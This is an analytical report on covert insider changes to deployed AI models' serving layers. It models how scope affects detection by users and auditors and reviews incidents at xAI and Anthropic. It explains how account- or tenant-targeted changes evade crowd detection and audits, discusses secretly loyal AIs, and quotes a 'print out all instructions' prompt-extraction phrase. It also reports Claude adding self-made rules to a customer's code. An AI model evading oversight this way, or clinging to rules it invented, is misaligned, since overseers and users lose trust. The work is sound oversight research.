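# Global and narrowly targeted covert changes to deployed AI models: who notices, and what targeting costs an insider

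## What a serving-layer change is and how its scope is set

A serving-layer change is an alteration to the software that handles requests to an AI model and the answers it returns. The companies that build the most capable models mostly run them in data centres rather than releasing them to the public as files. The serving layer is the ordinary software around each model that identifies the customer, picks a machine, screens the request, turns the model's numbers into text and screens the text. It is separate from the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and from the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types). A change to the serving layer can alter the answers without changing the weights or the prompt.

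The scope of a change is the set of requests to which it applies. A global change applies to every request to a product, while a targeted change applies only to requests that meet a condition, such as coming from a certain account, country or business customer, touching a certain topic, or falling into a random share of traffic. Millions of people have a chance to notice a change that reaches everybody, but only forty do if it reaches forty accounts. This makes it plausible that crowds of users tend to catch global changes and may miss targeted ones, though that claim is harder to support than it looks.

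### One request, from the user to the answer

Suppose an employee of an accountancy firm in Lyon types a question about depreciation into a chatbot that her firm pays for. Her firm is a tenant, meaning a business customer whose users share one contract and configuration. The service uses the login or key sent with her question to look up her subscription, her country, her employer's contract and any product experiments in which the chatbot's provider has enrolled her. These details can be attached to her request, so the software can treat it differently from anyone else's.

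Next, the service chooses where to run the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this stage in unusual public detail for Claude, the company's model. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Separate pools of servers handle short inputs and very long ones, and a load balancer spreads the traffic. Routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages are likely to go to the server that handled the earlier one. Anthropic aims for the same quality on every platform, but in August 2025 a routing error sent some requests to the wrong pool, and those users got worse answers. When a company keeps several models behind one product name, the router also picks the model.

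Input filters then scan the question. These are usually classifiers, smaller models that sort text into permitted and prohibited kinds, and they can let a request through, block it or divert it to a different model. (The order of these stages varies from one company to another.)

For each next word, or piece of a word, the model produces a probability for every candidate, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called decoding. Anthropic describes one common decoding rule, top-p sampling, in which the software ranks the candidates, keeps them from the top down until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. With four candidates at 0.70, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005 and a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the first three, which add up to 0.995, and the fourth can never be drawn. Another setting,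 temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidate. Anyone who edits these settings, or the code that applies them, changes what users read. Because the draw is random, an unaltered service will also answer the same question differently at different times, so one odd answer is weak evidence that the service has been changed.

Output filters run last. They can block the finished text, cut it, or add something such as a warning or a link. The accountant in Lyon then reads the result, but she can't see the pool, filters or decoding settings that produced it. An auditor who compared the weights and system prompt with their approved copies would find that both matched, even if somebody had changed any of these stages.

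### Why narrow scope is normal

Engineers routinely set the scope of a change as one field in a configuration. They do so for good reasons, and none of this machinery exists for tampering.

The most common reason to limit a change to some users is caution. Engineers at Anthropic release changes to small "canary" groups first, alongside benchmarks and spot checks, so that a fault hurts few people. Product teams also test new versions on a random share of users and compare the results with everyone else's. A company may have to withhold a feature in one country that it may legally offer in another, so the software checks the user's country. Business customers also ask for their own settings. A bank might want the assistant to decline questions about individual shares, and that setting would apply only to the bank's staff.

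Safety routing is narrower still, because it depends on what a person asks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safeguards diverted some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that this made it impossible to measure Fable 5 directly. It added that a test score taken with the safeguards' classifiers on may not stay accurate, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

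Each of these arrangements consists of a condition and an action taken when the condition holds. An illegitimate targeted change would have the same structure. It would differ in who approved it and who knows about it, which the rule itself doesn't show. A rule that applies to a single tenant is therefore not unusual in itself, and a reviewer who finds one has to ask who wanted it. This also gives an illegitimate change some deniability, because whoever made it could plausibly explain it as a bug, an experiment or a policy if it were discovered.

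### Insiders, and the worry about secret loyalty

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the company's systems who uses it without authorisation or disclosure. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on covert tampering with AI systems, lists recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with ideological motives and people with grievances. It rates insiders as a moderately likely source of such attacks, below nation-states, and singles out executives. A senior leader can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the review that ought to catch him. Because he can authorise his own actions, disclosure is a better test than authorisation in his case. The report considers junior engineers a different risk because they work directly on the systems and attract less attention than executives.

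The larger worry is that a model used by millions might secretly serve someone. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, written for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an AI company executive or another powerful person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats the leaders of AI projects as the most serious risk, and in the extreme case imagines military systems that secretly obey one person. It also judged, in April 2025, that planting such a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the training takes a lot of technical work. Its concern was with later systems, once AI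 does much of that work.

Both works consider a loyalty trained into the model. A change to the serving layer could produce a similar effect for the people it reaches, even if the model itself is honest. It needs no training run, so the difficulty that reassured Forethought in 2025 does not apply. But it is a change to code or configuration, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that security tools can flag modified code, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour. Their threat model concentrates on training data and covers the serving layer only briefly.

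They do, however, give the clearest version of the argument about scope. They write that a model with a broad political slant is easy to expose because the slant shows up consistently, so an evaluator need only ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. A backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger, can stay inactive through every test. The same reasoning applies to the serving layer, where a change can also depend on the account. A trigger phrase would work for anyone who typed it, but if the change were limited to certain accounts, an outsider could keep asking the right question and never see the altered answer.

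### How a crowd catches a change

In crowd detection, ordinary users discover a change by noticing something odd, comparing it with what others see and publicising it. The change can go undetected if any of these steps fails.

A change to a deployed model can go unnoticed because the model's answers vary anyway. When users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic found it difficult to tell the first reports apart from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent and had persisted.

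When a user complains of altered behaviour, others have to check whether they can reproduce it by repeating the prompt. They can easily do so if the change is global or tied to a topic, because anyone can raise the topic. If the change is tied to an account or a tenant, someone outside it who repeats the prompt will get a normal answer and may conclude in good faith that the complaint was mistaken.

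Finally, the company or people whom others trust must believe someone's report of the change. An episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went through all three steps quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had for a time declined to use sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Several users of the social network X pointed out the instruction responsible, and Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for approval. Conditions were very favorable for detection by users, because they could point to the wording of the instruction. The edit was to the system prompt, not the serving layer, and nobody reported that it was aimed at selected users.

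Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that in November 2026 Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking app called Keeper, accused Claude of silently adding rules to his company's code that disregarded members' stated preferences about skin tone. He said this had affected about 6.5% of members. He published a code change that listed Claude as co-author and a test showing a preference being removed, and he offered to share his screen with independent researchers. He also claimed that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ, but he had not released the logs behind that claim. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that nobody had trained Claude to sabotage work, and that the behaviour looked like "overcaution", a tendency to cling to rules the model had made for itself during long tasks.

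Other customers were making similar accusations at the time, some of them because Claude had apologised when they confronted it. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, quotes the software founder Drew Breunig's objection that such confessions prove nothing, since chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. No evidence has emerged that an insider or a serving-layer change caused any of this, and Anthropic's explanation may well be correct. But Kozloski, a paying customer who had the altered code, still could not settle the matter in public, and it would be harder for someone who had only a few odd answers to show.

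### What evidence there is, and what is missing from it

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an insider at an AI company covertly changing a model's answers for selected users. Among the known insider cases, the Grok employee acted without approval, but the edit was not reported to target particular users. ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models, not for changing the answers given to chosen users (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). Three researchers left OpenAI over the handling of information, not over model behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

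The closest example of a hidden, narrow change to a deployed model was a company's own policy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's help with AI research. Fortune (2026) remarked that the company seemed to expect a backlash but did not specifically address one over these restrictions. The developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He called the interventions silent and believed the company had never announced any like them before. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. According to Soha, Arbus later said that the company had degraded such answers for the first two days after launch and that this had been a mistake. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, also reports the company as saying that it removed the undisclosed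 safeguards in June. So a company has applied a change to a few requests in ten thousand without telling the people affected at the time. The public knew about it because the company had published the policy, so it is unclear whether users would ever have discovered it themselves.

Direct cases are lacking, so the evidence has to come from related areas: public incidents at AI companies, most of them accidents; statistical tests for detecting a changed model from its answers alone; studies that compare what different accounts receive; and targeted tampering with other kinds of software, which investigators have sometimes reconstructed in full. All of this evidence is biased towards changes that were discovered, because a targeted change that nobody found leaves no record. Even for accidents, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish, and Anthropic said its postmortem gave more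 detail than it usually shares.

This bias is easy to underestimate. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders made ten global changes and ten targeted ones, and that nine of the global changes but only one of the targeted ones became public. Anyone counting the public cases would conclude that insiders prefer global changes by nine to one. Or suppose that insiders made five targeted changes, each with a one-in-ten chance of ever becoming public. The chance that all five stayed hidden would be 0.9^5, or about 59%, so today's empty record would be more likely than not. If the five had been global, each with a nine-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance of an empty record would be one in 100,000.

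## How the chance of detection depends on who is exposed

Whether users catch a covert change depends on how many people it reaches and on the noticing rate, which is how likely each person is to recognise the change and report it in a form others can use. If the change reaches n people with a noticing rate of q per day, they will produce an average of nq useful reports a day. A single odd report rarely persuades anybody, so suppose that nobody investigates until k people have described the same thing.

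### How many reports a change produces

If people report rarely and independently, the number of reports in a day follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = nq. The chance of exactly j reports is e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!. The chance of at least k reports is one minus the sum of the chances of 0 through k − 1 reports. For k = 3, this is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2). The table uses an illustrative noticing rate of one in a million a day.

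| People exposed | Expected reports a day | Chance of at least three in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | almost exactly 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.7% |
| 1 million | 1 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | about 2 in 100 billion |

Detection goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible as the number of people exposed falls from ten million to a hundred thousand. Below that, λ is small and the chance of three reports in a day is roughly λ³/6, so a change that reaches a tenth as many people is about a thousand times less likely to get three reports.

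Reports can also accumulate over time if someone keeps the old ones and connects them with new ones. A change that reaches a million people produces about 30 reports in a month. One that reaches 500 people produces an average of 0.18 reports in a year, which gives a 17% chance of at least one report and a 0.09% chance of at least three. The chance of detecting a narrow change therefore depends heavily on the threshold k. A company that follows up every credible report (k = 1) is nearly 200 times as likely to catch this one as a company that waits for three (k = 3).

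### Telling them apart from ordinary complaints

Companies regularly receive complaints even when no one has tampered with their models. If daily complaints follow a Poisson distribution with mean B, their standard deviation is √B, so the count falls within about √B of the mean on roughly two days in three.

Suppose B is 10,000, so the standard deviation, √B, is 100. The change that reached 100 million people in the table adds 100 reports a day, or one standard deviation. About one ordinary day in six is at least that far above average, so the change would not be detectable from the total on its first day. It would become detectable later, because the excess grows in proportion to time and the fluctuations grow only with its square root. After nine days there would be 900 extra reports against a usual fluctuation of 300, and chance alone produces an excess that large in about one in 740 such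 periods. The change that reached a million people adds one report a day, so its excess would take 90,000 days, or almost 250 years, to stand out as clearly.

Even a global change may therefore take a while to show up in the complaint totals. This fits what happened at Anthropic in August 2025, when it could not at first distinguish the early complaints about Claude from its usual feedback. In practice, the totals vary by more than √B because an outage or a news story can set off hundreds of complaints at once, which makes a change even harder to detect.

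Reading the complaints as well as counting them helps a great deal. Perhaps only one of the 10,000 complaints on a typical day is that the assistant is strangely enthusiastic about a particular bank, so a hundred such complaints would be unmistakable on the first day. Sorting complaints by customer can also help. At the same overall rate, a tenant with 500 users would file one ordinary complaint every twenty days, so three in a week would look odd. But a provider with 10,000 tenants of that size would see about 55 of them reach three complaints each week by chance, and would have to investigate them all. Sorting doesn't help if the affected people haven't noticed anything.

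### What two users learn by comparing answers

Users can detect a change that affects only some of them by comparing their answers and noticing differences. This common account of crowd detection doesn't explain how they would detect a global change, which is supposed to be easier to detect.

If a change affects a share f of users, the chance that it affects the first of two randomly chosen users but not the second is f(1 − f). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that it affects exactly one of them is 2f(1 − f). For a fully global change, f is 1 and the chance is zero, because both users get the altered service. The chance is highest, at one half, when the change affects half of all users. It is about 2% when f is 1%, and one in 100,000 when the change affects 500 people out of 100 million. The routing error at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model at first and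 16% in its worst hour, so the chance that it affected exactly one of two simultaneous requests to that model rose from 1.6% to 27%.

People have to catch a global change by comparing the service with something else. They can compare it with its own past if they have kept old answers or regularly asked it the same questions, but the open updates that companies make also change answers. They can compare it with rival products, but those differ from one another anyway. Or they can compare it with what they expected, which requires some knowledge of the subject. The Grok users who objected to an instruction shielding Musk and Trump were relying on their expectation that a chatbot should not have such an instruction.

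The formula gives the same result for f = 1% and f = 99%, but the second change reaches 99 times as many people and would produce 99 times as many reports. Comparison between users is therefore a minor way to discover a change, except when the change covers an intermediate share of traffic.

People don't choose whom to compare answers with at random. The accountant in Lyon who gets a strange answer about depreciation will probably ask the colleague at the next desk, who works for the same tenant. If the change applies to the whole tenant, the colleague gets the same answer and both may conclude that it is correct. The same thing can happen when a change applies to a whole country. Larger groups are better at finding differences, but only if they include both affected and unaffected people. Ten users drawn at random would include both 99.8% of the time if half of all users were affected and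 9.6% of the time if 1% were, whereas ten colleagues from one affected firm never would.

### Scope, conspicuousness and reproducibility

The chance of detecting a change depends on its conspicuousness as well as its scope, so a narrow change won't necessarily be harder to detect than a broad one. Conspicuousness is how far an altered answer departs from what its reader expects.

Suppose a fault gives forty users every answer in the wrong language. Nearly all of them would notice, and if half complained, the company would have twenty reports on the first day. Now suppose a change reaches 100 million users but only makes the assistant slightly more favorable to one airline. If each user had a one-in-a-billion chance of noticing and reporting it on a given day, the company would get one report every ten days on average. It would hear about the language fault first, although the airline change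 reaches 2.5 million times as many people.

Reproducibility is different again, and depends on what kind of condition sets the scope. Consider four changes that each affect one request in a thousand:

- If the condition is a topic, anyone can raise the topic and see the altered answer.
- If the software picks requests at random, anyone can repeat a prompt until the altered answer turns up. About 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. (This doesn't work if the software picks accounts at random, because an unaffected account stays unaffected.)
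- If the condition is a country, an outsider needs help from somebody there.
- If the condition is an account or a tenant, an outsider has to trust a recording of the affected person's screen or get her to lend him her login.

The chance of detection therefore depends on more than how much traffic a change affects. A topic-limited change and an account-limited change may be equally rare, but strangers can check whether a suspected topic-limited change exists in an afternoon, because any of them can ask the model about that topic.

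### How many accounts an outsider would need

An outside auditor, researcher or journalist can find a targeted change only if they use at least one affected account. If the change affects a share f of accounts, the chance that m randomly drawn accounts are all unaffected is (1 − f)^m. A 95% chance of including at least one affected account therefore requires m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is about 3/f for small f because ln(20) ≈ 3.

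If a change affects 1% of accounts, an auditor needs to sample about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The auditor needs about 30,000 if the change affects one account in 10,000, and about 600,000 if it affects 500 out of 100 million.

The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If 1,000 random accounts all behave normally, the auditor can be 95% confident that any change affects fewer than about 3 accounts in 1,000. In a service with 100 million users, such a change could still affect up to about 300,000 people. The result therefore supports only an upper limit on the share of accounts affected, not the stronger claim that the service treats everyone alike.

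Even these numbers are optimistic. An affected account in the sample reveals the change only if someone uses it to ask a question that brings the change out, and if the test has enough statistical power to distinguish the altered answer from ordinary variation. If each affected account has only an even chance of revealing the change, the auditor needs twice as many accounts. The sample also has to be random, which outsiders usually can't achieve. They can open new accounts, but none of these would belong to an affected bank or ministry. To test what a bank's staff receive, the auditor has to recruit the bank or its staff.

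### Whether people notice a biased assistant

Everything so far depends on q. The closest evidence on q comes from experiments in which researchers give people a biased assistant and record what they notice.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran an early experiment with GPT-3, a model now long out of date. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue one side. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view. Participants then said whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those whose view matched the assistant's noticed the imbalance. Among those it contradicted, 30%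 noticed, and more than half still called it balanced.

A change that reaches everybody also reaches the people who disagree with it, who are the most likely to complain, while a change that reaches only sympathetic readers avoids them. Still, the threefold difference in noticing between these two groups is much smaller than the 200,000-fold difference between 100 million users and 500.

Detection rates were also low with models newer than GPT-3. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, in which roughly three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) says the team ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, GPT-3.5 favoured standardised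 testing in schools. In the second, GPT-4 favoured one side on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

People did better in an experiment about politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants discussed obscure political topics with the model in one task and divided a city's budget with its help in another. When asked afterwards whether the model had been biased, 54% of those with a biased version said that it likely or definitely had. This is the highest rate among these experiments for people who had no warning, but someone who picked at random between the two "yes" answers and the two "no" answers would have been right half the time. The researchers were interested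 only in missed bias, so their analysis did not account for how many people with the neutral version also called it biased.

That omission matters because people also report things that never happened. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 509 people chatted with a bot that carried no label identifying it as AI. When asked later, 150 of them (29.5%) said they had seen such a label. Remembering a label differs from judging bias, but the result shows why a noticing rate means little without the corresponding rate among unaffected people. In the terms used earlier, false memories add to B.

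#### When the assistant has something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to testing conspicuousness on its own. In early 2026, the researchers had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored and varied how the system promoted them. When they instructed the model to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 22.3% of participants said afterwards that they had perceived bias. When they also told the model to hide what it was doing, 14.6% said so, but the share of people who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%.

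They also asked people who had perceived a bias which books the system had favoured. This matters for k, because reports match only if people name the same thing. Under open persuasion, 80% of the books these people named were sponsored. When the chatbot only put the sponsored books first, without praising them, 38% were, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. People exposed to the second kind of change would make few complaints, and they would disagree about what was favoured.

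*Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 experiment on advertising inside chatbot answers, had already found a similar gap. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, depending on the version of the chatbot they used. Fewer recognised them as advertising, and only 35% felt comfortable about their ability to tell. Users can easily see a brand name, but they have nothing to report unless they suspect that somebody put it there.

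#### When nobody asks

All these studies asked participants directly whether they had noticed something, but real users get no such prompt. To see what people do while they are busy with something else, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative moves, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming human feelings. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but four out of five never flagged a scripted one. The median flagging rate was zero in every group, including the groups that received an explanation of such tactics beforehand or warnings as they happened.

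Flagging did vary with the type of manipulation. Participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot pretended to be human-like and 4% of those in which it flattered them. Human coders found that the chatbot had not always followed its script, so some of the missed messages may have contained little to flag. This experiment is the best guide to q of those described here because participants had to act on their own initiative, though flagging took only a click.

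It also found that warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation, and asked for no written response, cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7% but did not increase flagging. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report manipulation, because users can ignore bad advice without telling anyone. Conversely, users may notice bias and still be influenced by it. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who recognised the model's bias were less influenced by it, although they add that their sample may have been too small to show this.

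People do sometimes notice manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a manipulative chatbot on twelve volunteers before their main experiment. It was often so blatant that the volunteers saw through it unaided, so the researchers made it subtler. The volunteers were well educated, came from the researchers' own networks and had been shown a notice that the chatbot might manipulate them, so ordinary users would probably do worse. One volunteer did notice something, describing "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", but hardly anyone could act on a report that vague.

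*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that most people correctly perceived whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right. People rated bots from the other side as more distant from their own politics than bots from their own side, but the effect was moderate and the two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal. People are also used to looking for political lean, but not for a faint preference for one supplier of accounting software.

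### From noticing to reporting

The experiments found noticing rates of roughly 10% to 50% when researchers asked, and much lower rates when they didn't. The table used one in a million for q. These figures are compatible because q covers several steps and the experiments mostly measure one of them.

Suppose that on a given day one user in a thousand asks about the affected subject, that one in ten of those recognises that something is wrong, and that one in a hundred of those who recognise it keeps the answer and publishes it with enough detail for others to check. These figures imply one such report per million users per day. Only the one-in-ten figure has any experimental support. The first figure varies by subject, and the last is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

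An error of that size matters most for medium-sized audiences. If q were ten times higher, the chance of three reports in a day would rise from 8% to 99.7% for a change that reached a million people, but would still be about one in 50 million for a change that reached 500. For 500 people to produce three reports in a day with 95% probability, q would have to be about 1.3%. That is far above the illustrative rate, though people who are checking on purpose could reach it.

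This also suggests how an organisation can most easily raise q. Training users to spot bias might double or triple the middle figure, but the last figure has much more room for improvement. An organisation can raise it by giving users an easy way to report a suspicious answer with the prompt, time and account attached.

### When reports are not independent

The Poisson model assumes that people report independently, but they influence one another, and for a global change this mostly speeds up discovery.

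Suppose someone posts an odd answer, 10,000 people read the post, and ten of them try the prompt and publish what they get. If the change is global or tied to a topic, most of the ten also see the altered answer, so publicity helps detection by turning one report into about ten. If the change affects only 500 of 100 million accounts, the expected number of affected people among the ten is 0.00005. The person who posted then gets ten replies saying that the service works normally, so publicity hurts detection.

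A first report may also teach readers what to look for. In the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored. Participants' average accuracy in identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, counting anyone who saw no bias as zero. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* had no comparable effect on flagging. This may be because Salvi and colleagues asked every participant about bias, while participants in *AI Watchdog* had to flag problems on their own initiative. Publicity may therefore help users give better answers when asked, without making many more of them come forward.

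Influence between users can also cause false alarms. Once a story about a tampered assistant is circulating, people reinterpret ordinary mistakes as signs of tampering, and k matching reports may appear when nothing has changed. The accusations against Claude in late 2026 spread partly because Claude apologised to customers who confronted it, although the apologies proved nothing. An investigator can guard against this by giving most weight to reports made before the story became public, since those are closest to the independent reports that the detection model assumes.

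The other weak assumption is that everyone has the same noticing rate. Most users probably never check anything, while a few developers, researchers and hobbyists ask a model the same questions every week and discuss the results in forums. Suppose one user in 10,000 is such a watcher, with a 1% chance of catching and reporting a change on any day, and nobody else reports anything. The average noticing rate is still one in a million, and a change that reaches 100 million people still produces a hundred reports a day.

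When only 500 people are exposed, the chance of detection depends on whether they include a watcher. A random group of that size has about a 5% chance of containing one. If it does, that person has a 26% chance of reporting the change within a month. If it doesn't, no one in the group will report the change, however long it lasts.

A business that buys an AI service can monitor it for changes. A bank with 500 users, for example, can ask its assistant the same 200 questions every Monday and keep the answers. The bank is inside the affected group, so it can reproduce what its staff see, unlike strangers in a forum. It is better to ask the questions from ordinary staff accounts in several departments, because a special test account might not receive the same service.

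## Incidents that reached every user

In four incidents in 2025, a change to a chatbot reached every user. Three involved xAI's Grok and one involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. In each case where the starting time is known, users were complaining within hours or days, roughly as calculated for audiences of that size. Most of the changes were to system prompts or model weights, so the incidents are better evidence about how the number of users and the scope of a change affect detection than about changes to the serving layer.

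### Grok in February 2025

The February edit to Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. It became public about a week after xAI released Grok 3, then its newest model, when an X user posted the line on 23 February (MacRumors, 2025). According to eWeek, an X user had obtained it by asking Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and telling it to "print out all instructions" it followed in answering.

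Grok's answer would hardly have revealed the edit. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok said it didn't have enough data to name anyone definitively, but called Musk "a notable contender". A reader could have taken this for ordinary caution, but the instruction itself was much harder to explain away.

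Babuschkin confirmed the edit the same day and said xAI had reversed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The change had reportedly slipped through review before a larger update. Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee, and xAI had not answered Jones's request to corroborate this by the time she published. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should", since xAI kept its prompts open. But The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only meant to stop the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

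None of these reports gives the time of the edit, so it is unclear how long users took to find it. Until Babuschkin confirmed the edit, the evidence depended on Grok's own output, and what chatbots say about their own instructions is unreliable. When Jones asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction, it first denied this and then called the episode "a blip".

A quieter change to the same answers followed. On 13 April The Decoder reported that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and instead answered that the question was difficult to settle. Two versions of the model still gave this answer when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder thought the consistency suggested a deliberate change, but its only evidence was the answers, and it could not say when the change had happened or who had made it.

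### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours.

xAI explained itself on Thursday night. In the statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 AM "PST" on 14 May. (California was on daylight time by then, so xAI probably meant local time.) The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. It did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever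 made the edit had got around xAI's review process.

This was again a change to the system prompt. It applied to the bot that answers people on X, where its answers are public, so anyone reading a conversation could see that something was wrong. The instruction concerned one political topic but also affected answers about baseball. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, fewer people would have seen the altered answers, and they would have needed some knowledge of the subject to object.

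Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. Users could see that both answers were objectionable, but not whether they had a common cause.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI edited Grok's prompt openly over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes a new line telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting towards the subject.

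In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a different change, an update to an "upstream code path" that brought a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. xAI saw the undesired replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM, at least three hours after xAI first saw the problem.

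xAI tested which lines of the instructions produced the behaviour and identified three, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. In a thread full of hate speech, that line led Grok to produce more of it.

xAI's accounts differ somewhat on who noticed first. The later statement says that the company observed the replies. On the day itself, the Grok account said xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited "the millions of users on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

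This incident came closest to a serving-layer change. Jewish Insider quotes a letter in which xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the posts came from the code path, not the underlying model. The fault was in software that handled requests, but it took effect by changing the instructions the model received. Czopek gives more weight to Grok's training, its public instructions and the material it draws on. People outside xAI could not inspect the code, so they could not establish how much each factor contributed.

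### What publishing the prompts achieved

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and a team to watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

The publication of Grok's prompts let outsiders test for changes too gradual for one user to notice. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under different prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder reports that the Times concluded xAI had systematically pushed the answers to the right. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided the question under the prompt of 16 May but made a definite claim under the one from July. The comparison required the old prompts, so few users could repeat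 it with a service that keeps its past settings secret.

But a published prompt shows only what the company puts in the file. xAI blamed the July posts on lines from old code, which are worded differently from the new lines that Czopek and Michigan Public quote. Someone who checked the published changes that weekend could have worried about the right subject and still missed the instructions xAI later blamed.

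A model can also behave in ways that its prompt doesn't specify. Later in July, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions, although The Decoder noted that its official prompt did not tell it to. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt and published the change.

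### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

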